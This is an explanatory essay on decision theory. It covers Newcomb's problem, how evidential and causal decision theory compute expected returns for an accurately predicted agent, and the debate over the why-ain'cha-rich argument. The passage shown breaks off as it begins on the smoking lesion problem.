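# How an agent whose choices are accurately predicted should judge its own long-run returns

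## What does it mean for a predicted agent to have a long-run return?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A predicted agent faces a predictor, another party that forecasts what the agent will do and acts on that forecast without waiting for the choice. The agent's payoff depends partly on the forecast. In most textbook choices, by contrast, nobody has fitted the payoffs to the person choosing. A roulette wheel, for example, has the same odds for every player.

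When choices are accurately predicted, agents who choose one way can end up far richer, on average, than agents who choose the other way. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a reason to choose as the richer agents do. The dispute is about averages, but an agent that chooses only once receives a single payoff. Newcomb's problem, the standard example, is the easiest place to see where the averages come from.

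### Newcomb's problem

An agent can take either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast which the agent will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this but not what the forecast was.

| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
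|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) is about that essay's influence. Martin Gardner described the problem to readers of *Scientific American* in his July 1973 column, and they sent in many letters. His 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, presented Nozick's reactions to the letters.

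Nozick set out two arguments about Newcomb's problem. According to the expected-utility argument, an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque box empty, and an agent who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly find it full, so the agent should one-box. According to the dominance argument, the money is already in the opaque box or already absent, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent should two-box. Nozick thought both arguments were powerful and saw the task as explaining what is wrong with one of them.

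The details of Newcomb's problem vary between authors. In Nozick's version, a predictor who foresees that the agent will decide by some random event leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gains nothing by tossing a coin. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, complains that the contributors to that collection use the name for several different problems. In the version that matters for long-run returns, the agent's act is evidence of what the predictor forecast but has no influence on the forecast.

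### States and the two formulas

An expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, gives the example of a bettor who is 75% confident that the horse Red Cadeaux will win a race and 25% confident that Dunaden will. The bettor values a winning bet on Red Cadeaux at 8, a winning bet on Dunaden at 10, and a losing bet at 0. The expected value of betting on Red Cadeaux is (8 × 0.75) + (0 × 0.25) = 6, and that of betting on Dunaden is (10 × 0.25) + (0 × 0.75) = 2.5, so the bettor should back Red Cadeaux.

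The bet doesn't affect the race or give any evidence about its outcome, so the bettor can use either the probability that Red Cadeaux wins or the probability that Red Cadeaux wins *given that the bettor backs it*. For a predicted agent these probabilities differ, and the agent has to know which to use.

The agent also has to know which states the probabilities apply to. A state fully specifies how outcomes depend causally on the agent's act, and the act cannot influence which state holds. David Lewis called such a state a "dependency hypothesis". Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* defends a reading on which each dependency hypothesis is a list of conditionals, one for every available act, giving the chances of the outcomes if the agent performed that act. Newcomb's problem needs only two states. If the box is full, the agent would get $1,000,000 by one-boxing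 and $1,001,000 by two-boxing. If it is empty, the agent would get nothing by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by this formula:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(AK)

Causal decision theory (CDT), in the form that Lewis gave it, ranks them by this one:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(AK)

Both sums run over the states K. The term u(AK) is how much the agent values performing act A in state K. P(K | A) is the agent's confidence in K supposing that it performs A, and P(K) is its confidence in K without that supposition. Ahmed's slogan for EDT is "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." CDT is a family of theories that handle conditionals and chances differently, but this formula is adequate for all of them in Newcomb's problem.

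Nozick's reason for leaving out the supposition, even though doing so can seem to discard information, was the case of a person who does not know which of two men is their father. One of the men carried a gene that causes a fatal disease in middle age and also inclines people towards scholarship. The person would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but takes up baseball because an academic career would be a sign of having the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice of career changes the person's estimate of who their father is, but not who he is. Nozick also warned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one simply by resembling it, and a one-boxer can accept the verdict about baseball but deny that Newcomb's problem is relevantly similar.

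CDT's totals depend on how states are defined, while EDT's do not. One could instead divide the possibilities into "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", as Nozick did in presenting the expected-utility argument. If an agent gave these fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the causal formula would favour one-boxing by a wide margin. But that would misuse the formula, because "the predictor was right" is not a state. Once the box is full or empty, the agent's own act determines whether the forecast is right.

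### The returns at 90% reliability

Reliability is the probability that the predictor forecast an act, given that the agent performs that act. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, sets it at 90% in a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica works out the expected returns on a napkin:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

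Wells observes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the expected return on an option is its evidential expected value, V, so the phrase "expected return" is not neutral here.

The predictor does not need to be nearly this good. Let r be the reliability, the same for both acts. One-boxing has the higher expected return when

r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so the condition becomes 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents reached the same figure. A predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand. At 60% reliability, the return is $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both.

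If the predictor's reliability differs between the acts, one-boxing has the higher return exactly when the two reliabilities add up to more than 1.001. A high overall success rate does not guarantee this. If a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, and nearly everyone in the population one-boxes, its forecasts are nearly always correct. Yet its reliability is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, which adds up to only 1, and two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

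In these calculations, each additional dollar is worth as much as the last. The political scientist William Riker suggested to Gardner that one-boxers and two-boxers might value money differently, and Nozick replied that they need not differ in how they choose among ordinary gambles. Even if the value of money were proportional to the square root of the amount, so that a second million added much less than the first, the required reliability would rise only to about 0.508.

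For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the box is full:

U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever p is. It is the content of the transparent box, which a two-boxer collects in both states.

The size of the returns depends on p, though the gap between them does not, and Erica presses Chloe on this. An agent that expects to one-box should also expect a full box. If q is its confidence that it will one-box, and the predictor is 90% reliable, then p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

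| Agent's confidence that it will one-box | Probability that the box is full | U(one-box) | U(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Both of EDT's figures appear in this table. The $900,000 is the return on one-boxing for an agent certain to one-box, and the $101,000 is the return on two-boxing for an agent certain to two-box. EDT compares these figures across rows, while CDT compares the returns on one-boxing and two-boxing within a single row.

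The same contrast appears in a population. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes the average outcome among those who perform an act from the average if an outside intervention made everybody perform it. Among 100 agents, half of whom one-box, a predictor that is right about exactly 90% of each half fills 50 boxes, 45 for one-boxers and 5 for two-boxers. The one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000. With the same boxes, the average would be $500,000 if someone had made all 100 agents one-box and $501,000 if someone had made them all two-box. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, made a similar point when he objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they ought to compare the alternatives open to one person.

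### From one choice to a long run

An agent that faces the boxes once cannot receive the expected return of $900,000, because no cell of the payoff table contains that sum. The weak law of large numbers relates this figure to the agent's average return over many rounds. Suppose an agent one-boxes repeatedly, the probabilities stay the same, and the rounds are independent. Then for any margin, however small, the probability that the agent's average return is within that margin of its expected return approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows.

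The average return from one-boxing settles near $900,000 over many rounds because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A single round at 90% reliability has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of $300,000. The standard deviation of the average over n rounds is $300,000 divided by the square root of n, which is $30,000 after 100 rounds and $3,000 after 10,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity strays far from its mean, the average over 10,000 rounds has at most a 1 in 100 chance of missing $900,000 by $30,000 or more.

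The number of rounds in a "long" run depends on how reliable the predictor is. At 90% reliability, the expected return from one-boxing is $799,000 higher than from two-boxing, and the gap shows up within a handful of rounds. At 51%, the expected returns are $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing, while the standard deviation of a single round's payoff is about $500,000. An observer would need about 1,400 rounds of each choice before the expected gap was even as large as one standard deviation of the difference between the average payoffs.

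Chloe asks why any of this matters, since a two-boxer might be lucky in the long run too. Erica concedes that this is possible, but answers that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, provided it is the same choice, and that the long run replaces a choice under uncertainty with one whose result is as close to certain as anyone likes. However, an expected value is useful even without repetition. Titelbaum points out in *Decision Theory* that expectations also change in the right way when an investor's beliefs change. Someone who grows more confident of a good earnings report should pay more for a share, and the expected value of the share rises accordingly.

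The law of large numbers turns probabilities into long-run frequencies, but the theorist has to supply the probabilities, so the law does not favour EDT over CDT. With P(K | A), an imagined agent that always one-boxes finds the box full in 90% of rounds, and one that always two-boxes finds it full in 10%. If the theorist uses P(K) instead, both agents find the box full equally often, and the two-boxer finishes $1,000 a round ahead. Chloe proposes something like this second calculation, arguing that the two agents should have the same opportunities.

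### Conditions on the imagined repetition

The repetition is meant to help us think about a single choice, and it works only if the choice in each round is the same as the original. Erica counts choices as the same only if they involve the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. To help ensure this, Wells has the agent always believe that it is making a one-off decision, and forget all its past decisions and their outcomes between rounds. The calculation also requires that the agent's choice in one round not affect later forecasts.

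If the agent knew that a thousand rounds lay ahead, it could plan for the whole series. A cautious person may refuse a single favourable bet with a large possible loss but accept a thousand such bets, because the total is much more predictable. Their choice in the series would therefore be a poor guide to what they would do with a single bet. The predictor's task would also be different, because it would be forecasting an agent that was planning for the whole series.

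An agent that remembers past rounds has evidence that a first-time player lacks. Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and has found the predictor right every time. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from a track record, this player's confidence that the next forecast is right should be 20,001 in 20,002. Less striking records would also shift the agent's estimate of the predictor a little after every round. P(K | A) would then drift, and the agent would face different probabilities in round 500 than in round 1.

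If two-boxing now influenced later forecasts and lowered the chance of a full box in the next round by more than a tenth of a percentage point, it would cost more than the $1,000 it gained, and CDT would count that loss as well.

Under these conditions, the agent computes its long-run return from its probabilities when it chooses. It could never observe the return accumulating, because it forgets each round before the next begins.

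### How people choose

Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, Nozick counted 89 for taking only the opaque box and 37 for taking both. The other 22 writers proposed cheating or rejected the problem as impossible or inconsistent. More professional philosophers favour taking both boxes than only one. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, last surveyed the profession in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31.2% towards taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The shares exceed 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) The other 714 of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

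## Do the one-boxers' higher returns show that one-boxing is rational?

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers, who are poorer on average, with the question Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers now call the reasoning behind it the why-ain'cha-rich argument. It infers that a rule is rational from the higher average wealth of those who follow it. Nobody disputes that one-boxers are richer on average. Wells points out that no survey of actual players is needed, because anyone who accepts the description of Newcomb's problem already has reason to believe it. The dispute is over the inference, which one-boxers can state in at least three ways.

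### Maximising expected return

The shortest version of the argument has two premises: one-boxing has the highest expected return, and an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. The conclusion is that one-boxing is the only rational option.

Wells objects that, because an option's expected return is its V, the second premise states EDT, which causalists deny. A causalist could replace V with U, and a parallel argument would then favour two-boxing by $1,000. Neither argument would help someone who had not yet chosen between V and U.

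### Foreseeably better returns

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, rest the argument on what people can know in advance. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their reasoning in four steps:

1. One-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
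4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to choose the option that everyone knows does better on average, even if that option is irrational according to CDT. On their view, a two-boxer cannot blame bad luck for the small payoff, because that payoff was predictable.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard causalist reply in 1978. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality, they wrote, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before the act and is not caused by it. Two-boxers, he wrote, "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have left with nothing by taking one box, and a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000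 would have left with $1,001,000 by taking both.

If this is right, "foreseeably does better" in the third step is ambiguous. It may mean that people who one-box will end up richer than people who two-box, which is true. But the fourth step requires it to mean that a particular agent would end up richer by one-boxing than by two-boxing. A causalist denies this, because the box is already full or empty, and either way one-boxing would leave the agent $1,000 poorer.

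In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed concedes that two-boxing is the best act given the agent's situation, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists merely have an intuition that what would have happened otherwise matters to rational choice, and that they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who attend to such things do worse. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a discussion of Ahmed's argument, Schwarz replies that practical rationality is about making the best of one's situation. He adds that evidentialists also rely on an intuition, that what matters is what *will* happen if one acts a certain way, and that they give up a guaranteed $1,000 for it.

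Schwarz also argues that a higher average return doesn't show that a choice is rational. First-class passengers are much richer on average than economy passengers, and travellers choose their own tickets, yet nobody should buy a first-class ticket in order to be rich. An evidentialist can answer that travellers already know their bank balances, so buying the ticket gives them no new evidence about their wealth.

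Ahmed gives a similar answer about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Gibbard and Harper had used against the argument from higher returns. He holds that whether a return is foreseeable depends on what the agent knows when it chooses, and someone who sees an empty box cannot foresee getting $1,000,000 from it. In Gallow's dialogue, a player called Fred sees $1,000,000 in one box and leaves the $1,000 in the other. He ends up richer than Erica and Chloe, who each saw an empty box, but even Erica, the one-boxer, agrees that he chose badly.

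The restriction answers the counterexamples, but Schwarz thinks it also makes EDT a premise of the argument. The relevant averages are now the returns that the agent expects conditional on each act, given its evidence at the time, so judging a rule by them amounts to asking whether it agrees with EDT. The argument therefore will not persuade anyone who doubts EDT, but dropping the restriction would make it support first-class tickets and Fred's choice. Weatherson adds that evidentialists cannot consistently rely on such averages, because in other games they foreseeably end up poorer than some causalists.

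### The best explanation of the gap

Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average than people who follow CDT. According to the argument, the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not, so we should believe this explanation. This version does not define rationality as maximising expected return, and inferences like it are often sound. For example, if two people regularly receive the same gamble, and one pays for it while the other takes it for free, the first person's bad choices explain why the second is richer.

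Pre-rewarding is a rival explanation for the one-boxers' higher returns in Newcomb's problem. Wells illustrates it with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the predictor is replaced by an observer who looked at the agent yesterday. The observer put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it judged that the agent had blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes every month and nearly always makes $1,000.

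Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time, while Green takes all the money available. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to follow an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb, while other people tend to follow a "sane theory" that recommends two-boxing. The followers of the insane theory will be far richer because the observer usually gives blue-eyed people a chance at the million and usually denies it to everyone else, so their wealth is no evidence that the theory is right.

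Wells supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and predicts one-boxing exactly when the scan shows a certain neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. Having E would then explain why one-boxers find full boxes, just as eye colour explains Blue's wealth, regardless of who chose well.

One weakness of the analogy is that agents in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes. Wells notes that once an agent knows its eyes are green, one-boxing is no evidence that they are blue. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, as CDT does, so the insane theory is not EDT.

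Suppose the observer is right 90% of the time about each eye colour. A green-eyed agent can expect $100,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing, and a blue-eyed agent can expect $900,000 and $901,000. Two-boxers therefore average $1,000 more than one-boxers with the same eye colour. But an agent facing Newcomb's problem does not know whether it has E, so it cannot sort the players this way. One-boxers average far more among people who know only what the agent knows, and an evidentialist can say that this difference is what matters.

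The difference would disappear if the agent in Bluecomb didn't know its eye colour and one-boxing were evidence that its eyes are blue. But EDT would then recommend one-boxing, and Bluecomb would be another Newcomb problem. Someone already inclined to one-box could say the same about it as about the original.

Bluecomb therefore does not show that two-boxing is rational, but it still weakens the inference to the best explanation, because the cause of a gap between two groups does not depend on what their members know about themselves. If E determines who finds a full box, it explains why one-boxers are rich even if none of them has seen a brain scan. The agent's ignorance of E affects what it should expect from each act, but the original dispute between EDT and CDT is over whether that expectation should guide its choice.

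### Lewis's asymmetry

The causalist reply would be stronger if evidentialists had to accept it too. Lewis asked whether everyone could agree that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich and rational people not, whatever rationality turns out to be. He regretfully concluded that they could not all agree on this.

A causalist facing Newcomb's problem can be sure, as she chooses, that the predictor has attached a large reward in advance to the choice she thinks irrational and not to the one she thinks rational. An evidentialist can never be sure of this. If she expected only one choice to come with a large enough advance reward, that expectation would make the choice better news, so EDT would recommend it. A predictor could still enrich people who violate EDT, but only by surprise, whereas two-boxers do not claim to be surprised by what the boxes contain.

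Lewis proved the point by imagining that the predictor changes sides. It announces that it will leave the million exactly when it forecasts that the agent will make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If EDT counts neither choice as irrational, it will leave nothing. The agent is convinced, or nearly so, that the forecast is correct. Let M be the proposition that the million is there. One-boxing has the lower evidential value exactly when

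P(M | one-box) < P(M | two-box) + 0.001

where 0.001 is the $1,000 as a fraction of the million. There are three possibilities:

- One-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so P(M | one-box) is near 1 and P(M | two-box) is near 0. But with those probabilities one-boxing has the higher value.
- Two-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, the probabilities are reversed, and two-boxing has the higher value.
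- The two choices are tied. The predictor then never leaves a million, so two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 and there is no tie.

Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so nobody could face such a predictor.

Some people suggested to Lewis in discussion that the first possibility is coherent after all. An evidentialist who is certain that she will choose rationally might infer that there is no million, and then take both boxes to get the thousand. She gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so P(M | one-box) is undefined and the contradiction does not arise. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do. If she is certain, EDT has no decision left to assess.

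*Poor one-boxers*, a 2012 post on Schwarz's blog, describes a near-reversal in which two-boxers usually end up richer. A pensioner cares only about how much money they can spend today. Each morning the pension pays $1,000 if the pensioner took two boxes the day before, and $100 otherwise. The pensioner then faces a Newcomb problem with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. An evidentialist one-boxes and usually has $200 a day, while a causalist two-boxes and usually has $1,010.

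This case does not refute Lewis's claim. The day's pension has already arrived when the pensioner faces the boxes, and today's choice is no evidence about it, so the evidentialist never believes that taking both boxes today comes with a larger pre-reward for today. The case does show that people can be steadily richer because they follow a theory, even though they made none of their choices to get the extra money.

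Lewis called the result a "standoff", since each side can consistently keep its own view of whether the two-boxers' relative poverty shows that they chose irrationally. The asymmetry does not favour EDT, because it follows from EDT's definition. EDT always recommends the act that would be the best news, so its followers can never expect better news from another act. CDT similarly guarantees that a causalist, by the probabilities she uses when choosing, never expects that another act would have brought about more.

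### Did the two-boxer have an opportunity to get the million?

The causalist reply depends on the claim that two-boxers who found an empty box never had an opportunity to get $1,000,000. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges this claim with examples from the debate about free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described cases in which someone stands ready to force a person to do something, but never has to step in because the person does it anyway. The person seems responsible for the act even though they could not have done otherwise.

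In Ahmed's version, a neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can press a button marked M, for McCain, or one marked O, for Obama. The chip can detect a neural pattern that always occurs shortly before Jones decides to press M, though the pattern does not guarantee that decision. Ahmed describes four cases, which differ in what Black does if the chip detects the pattern.

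| Case | What Black does if the chip detects the pattern | Jones's opportunities, according to Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Makes Jones choose Obama and vote for him | None to vote for McCain |
| F2 | Nothing | Can vote for McCain |
| F3 | Reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama | Can press M, but cannot vote for McCain |
| F4 | Reprograms the machine so that both buttons pay $1,000,000 | Can press M, but cannot press M and miss the million |

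In F4 the buttons no longer record votes, O pays an extra $1,000, and Jones knows how everything works. In all four cases the pattern never occurs and Jones presses O.

F4 is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Pressing O pays $1,000 more whether or not the pattern has occurred, so CDT recommends O. EDT recommends M as long as Jones thinks the pattern occurs less than 99.9% of the time when people press O.

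Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because he had an opportunity to press M and no opportunity to press M without getting the million. Ahmed concludes only that the causalist reply fails in F4 if Black takes away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain in F1.

One objection is that Jones could not have pressed M in F4, because the pattern that must precede that choice was absent. Ahmed answers that outside interference removes opportunities in a way that the agent's own brain states may not, and that Jones could have waited and pressed M later. The objection does not require a perfect link between the pattern and the choice. A prisoner behind a combination lock with 100 million settings might open it by luck, but nobody would say the prisoner has a real opportunity to leave.

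Causalists have a better reply, which Ahmed acknowledges. They can define an agent's opportunities by what it would have obtained by acting otherwise, holding fixed everything that its act does not cause. When Jones chose, the pattern had not occurred and Black had transferred no money, so pressing M would have paid nothing. By this definition, then, Jones had no opportunity to get the million. But the same definition implies that he could have voted for McCain in F1, because the chip had detected nothing and Black was not interfering. The reply still works if causalists deny that Black removes Jones's alternatives in F1. Philosophers who use such cases in the free-will debate typically say that he does, but a causalist with no stake in that debate loses little by disagreeing.

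Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in this causal sense is a good enough excuse. In a case by William MacAskill, the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame a two-boxer for betting with other people's lives. But the higher stakes do not change the structure of the problem, and a causalist will answer that taking the gum as well does not cause any child to die, since the wish is already either in the box or not.

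Elsewhere, Ahmed proposes defining an agent's opportunities by the agent's own confidence. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the essay collection of the same name, Spencer objects that one could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them.

### Two professors and some electric shocks

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2019) tests both theories in a short play. In its version of the why-ain'cha-rich argument, which uses pain instead of money, Professor Causey, a causalist, keeps putting a finger into special electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they touch it and shocks them slightly harder if they don't. If it predicts that they will leave it alone, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching the outlet is better whichever prediction it has made. Yet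 Causey gets a shock every time and has never heard the melody, while the children and first-year students who leave the outlets alone come to no harm.

Professor Evidentia, an evidentialist, wants her visitor, Ms. Neutra, to receive as few shocks as possible. A week ago, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire a stun gun at Neutra, which would give her one shock. If it predicted that Evidentia would fire, it left Neutra alone, and if it predicted that she would not, it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Visitors who are shot almost always suffer one shock in total, and those who are not almost always suffer twenty, so Evidentia prepares to fire. Neutra remembers what the device did and asks her not to. When Neutra tries to say what she remembers, Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would persuade her not to fire, and not firing would be a sign that Neutra had already received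 the twenty shocks.

Neutra decides that both professors are irrational, but they reply that their choices have the same structure. Touching the outlet and sparing Neutra both correspond to two-boxing, so anyone who would leave the outlet alone should also fire the stun gun.

Elga agrees with the professors about the structure. He conjectures that incidental details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the cases. For example, a reader may half suspect that the outlets are ordinary, in which case CDT would also say to leave them alone. He concludes that each side needs both an attractive theory and an explanation of why the opposing intuition is tempting. This matters for the why-ain'cha-rich argument because the averages are equally lopsided in both scenes. Someone who thinks that Causey's record of shocks settles the matter has to explain why the visitors' record does not justify Evidentia.

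### Deadlock

Adam Bales argued in 2018 that the why-ain'cha-rich argument cannot settle the dispute. He compares it to a bad argument for CDT that has two premises: what we ought to do depends on what difference our acts make, and to make a difference is to cause something. An evidentialist can accept the first premise and reject the second, holding that an act makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for. The bad argument is therefore circular, and Bales thinks the why-ain'cha-rich argument is circular too.

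He asks when a comparison of people's returns reflects how rationally they chose. Suppose people with black or blonde hair can each press a button labelled "black" or one labelled "blonde". Those who press the button matching their hair get $1,000,000 if their hair is black and $100 if it is blonde, and those who press the other button get nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99, even though the blonde people who pressed "blonde" did the best they could.

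Bales concludes that a comparison is fair only if the people compared are in the same circumstances, apart from their decisions and whatever their decisions make a difference to. People's decisions make no difference to their hair colour, so the comparison between the two buttons is unfair. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. On a causal account of making a difference, the agent's choice makes no difference to those contents, so the comparison is unfair. On an evidential account it does, so the comparison can be fair. The one-boxers' higher returns can therefore count against CDT only if one has already rejected the causal account.

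Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break this stalemate with a different case. Houdini, a perfect predictor, decides what to put in three crates based on which one he foresees the agent taking. If he foresees A, A contains $1,000,000 and B contains more. If he foresees B, C contains more than B. If he foresees C, all three crates are empty. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware causalist will take C. She rules out A because B never pays less and sometimes pays more. Since she is sure she will not take A, she is sure Houdini did not foresee it, and she then rules out B in favour of C by the same reasoning. She ends up with nothing, while people who take A get $1,000,000.

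In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can at least say that two-boxers do better than one-boxers with the same boxes in front of them. A causalist can't say the same of people who take C, because their three crates are all empty and every choice pays the same. Hare and Hedden therefore see no stalemate here. Bales replies that the stalemate never depended on each side having a comparison in its favour. By the causal standard, people who take C do no worse than they would have done by taking A. Anyone who says they do worse must again reject the causal account of making a difference, and with it CDT.

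Bales firmly concludes that the why-ain'cha-rich argument succeeds only for someone who has already rejected CDT. He suggests more tentatively that people's ideas about what it means to make a difference may be so central to their understanding of rationality that no neutral argument could decide between the theories.

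## Does the predictor's record with other people tell the agent about itself?

The expected returns of $900,000 and $101,000 assume that the predictor's 90% reliability applies to the agent calculating them. An agent would normally learn the 90% figure from the predictor's record with other people. But the recorded figure may be wrong, and even a correct one may not apply to an agent that knows things about itself that the record doesn't cover.

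### Overall accuracy is the wrong figure

The predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 90% of the time if 900 of 1,000 players one-box. But it fills every box, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. A player who had heard only that the predictor was 90% accurate might expect to find an empty box after two-boxing, even though none of the 100 two-boxers did.

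The agent needs to know how much likelier a full box is if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes. One-boxing gives up a certain $1,000 for that extra chance of $1,000,000, so it has the higher expected return only if

P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box) > 0.001

This is equivalent to the two reliabilities adding up to more than 1.001. In the example both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. Another predictor facing the same 1,000 players could be equally accurate overall, or much less accurate, and still give a player reason to expect more from one-boxing.

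| Predictor | Correct forecasts | One-boxers with a full box | Two-boxers with a full box | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts one-boxing | 900 | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| 90% reliable for each act | 900 | 810 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 0.8 |
| 60% reliable for each act | 600 | 540 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.2 |

Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution if we know only that the predictor is usually right. Neal (2026) replies in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the natural reading requires the predictor to be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and that these two rates measure its skill regardless of how many players one-box. He also notes that EDT can give odd-looking advice when the two rates differ. If the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, the chance of getting the million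 is 20% for one-boxers and 10% for two-boxers. EDT then recommends giving up $1,000 for a box that is probably empty.

### The bystander and the player

Even the right conditional figures may describe a bystander's evidence better than the player's. Suppose a predictor scans each player for an initial inclination and fills the box if it detects an inclination to one-box. Half the players are inclined to one-box and half to two-box, and 90% of each group act on their inclination. A bystander who sees someone one-box can be 90% confident that the box is full. But a player who knows how the predictor works, and has noticed her own inclination to one-box, is already certain that the box is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

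| What the person knows about the player | V(one-box) | V(two-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the act | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| She was inclined to one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She was inclined to two-box | $0 | $1,000 |

EDT has to use the player's own probabilities, so it recommends two-boxing to anyone in the last two rows, just as it does to an agent in Bluecomb who knows her eye colour. Sjölander's formal models similarly distinguish population averages from an agent's subjective model of them. He proposes a "personal decision theory", on which agents choose the act they believe would maximise their *own* return.

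Neal finds the same gap in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) meant to mock two-boxers. A game-show oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But if she knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly two-box, as her friends' scorn for the previous one-boxer suggested, she could have worked out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. Taking only that box would have left her with nothing, however good Cassandra's record was.

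### The tickle defence

Philosophers have debated this kind of self-knowledge mostly through the smoking lesion problem. In it, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that smokers get cancer more often than other people only because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, yet nearly everyone thinks she should smoke.

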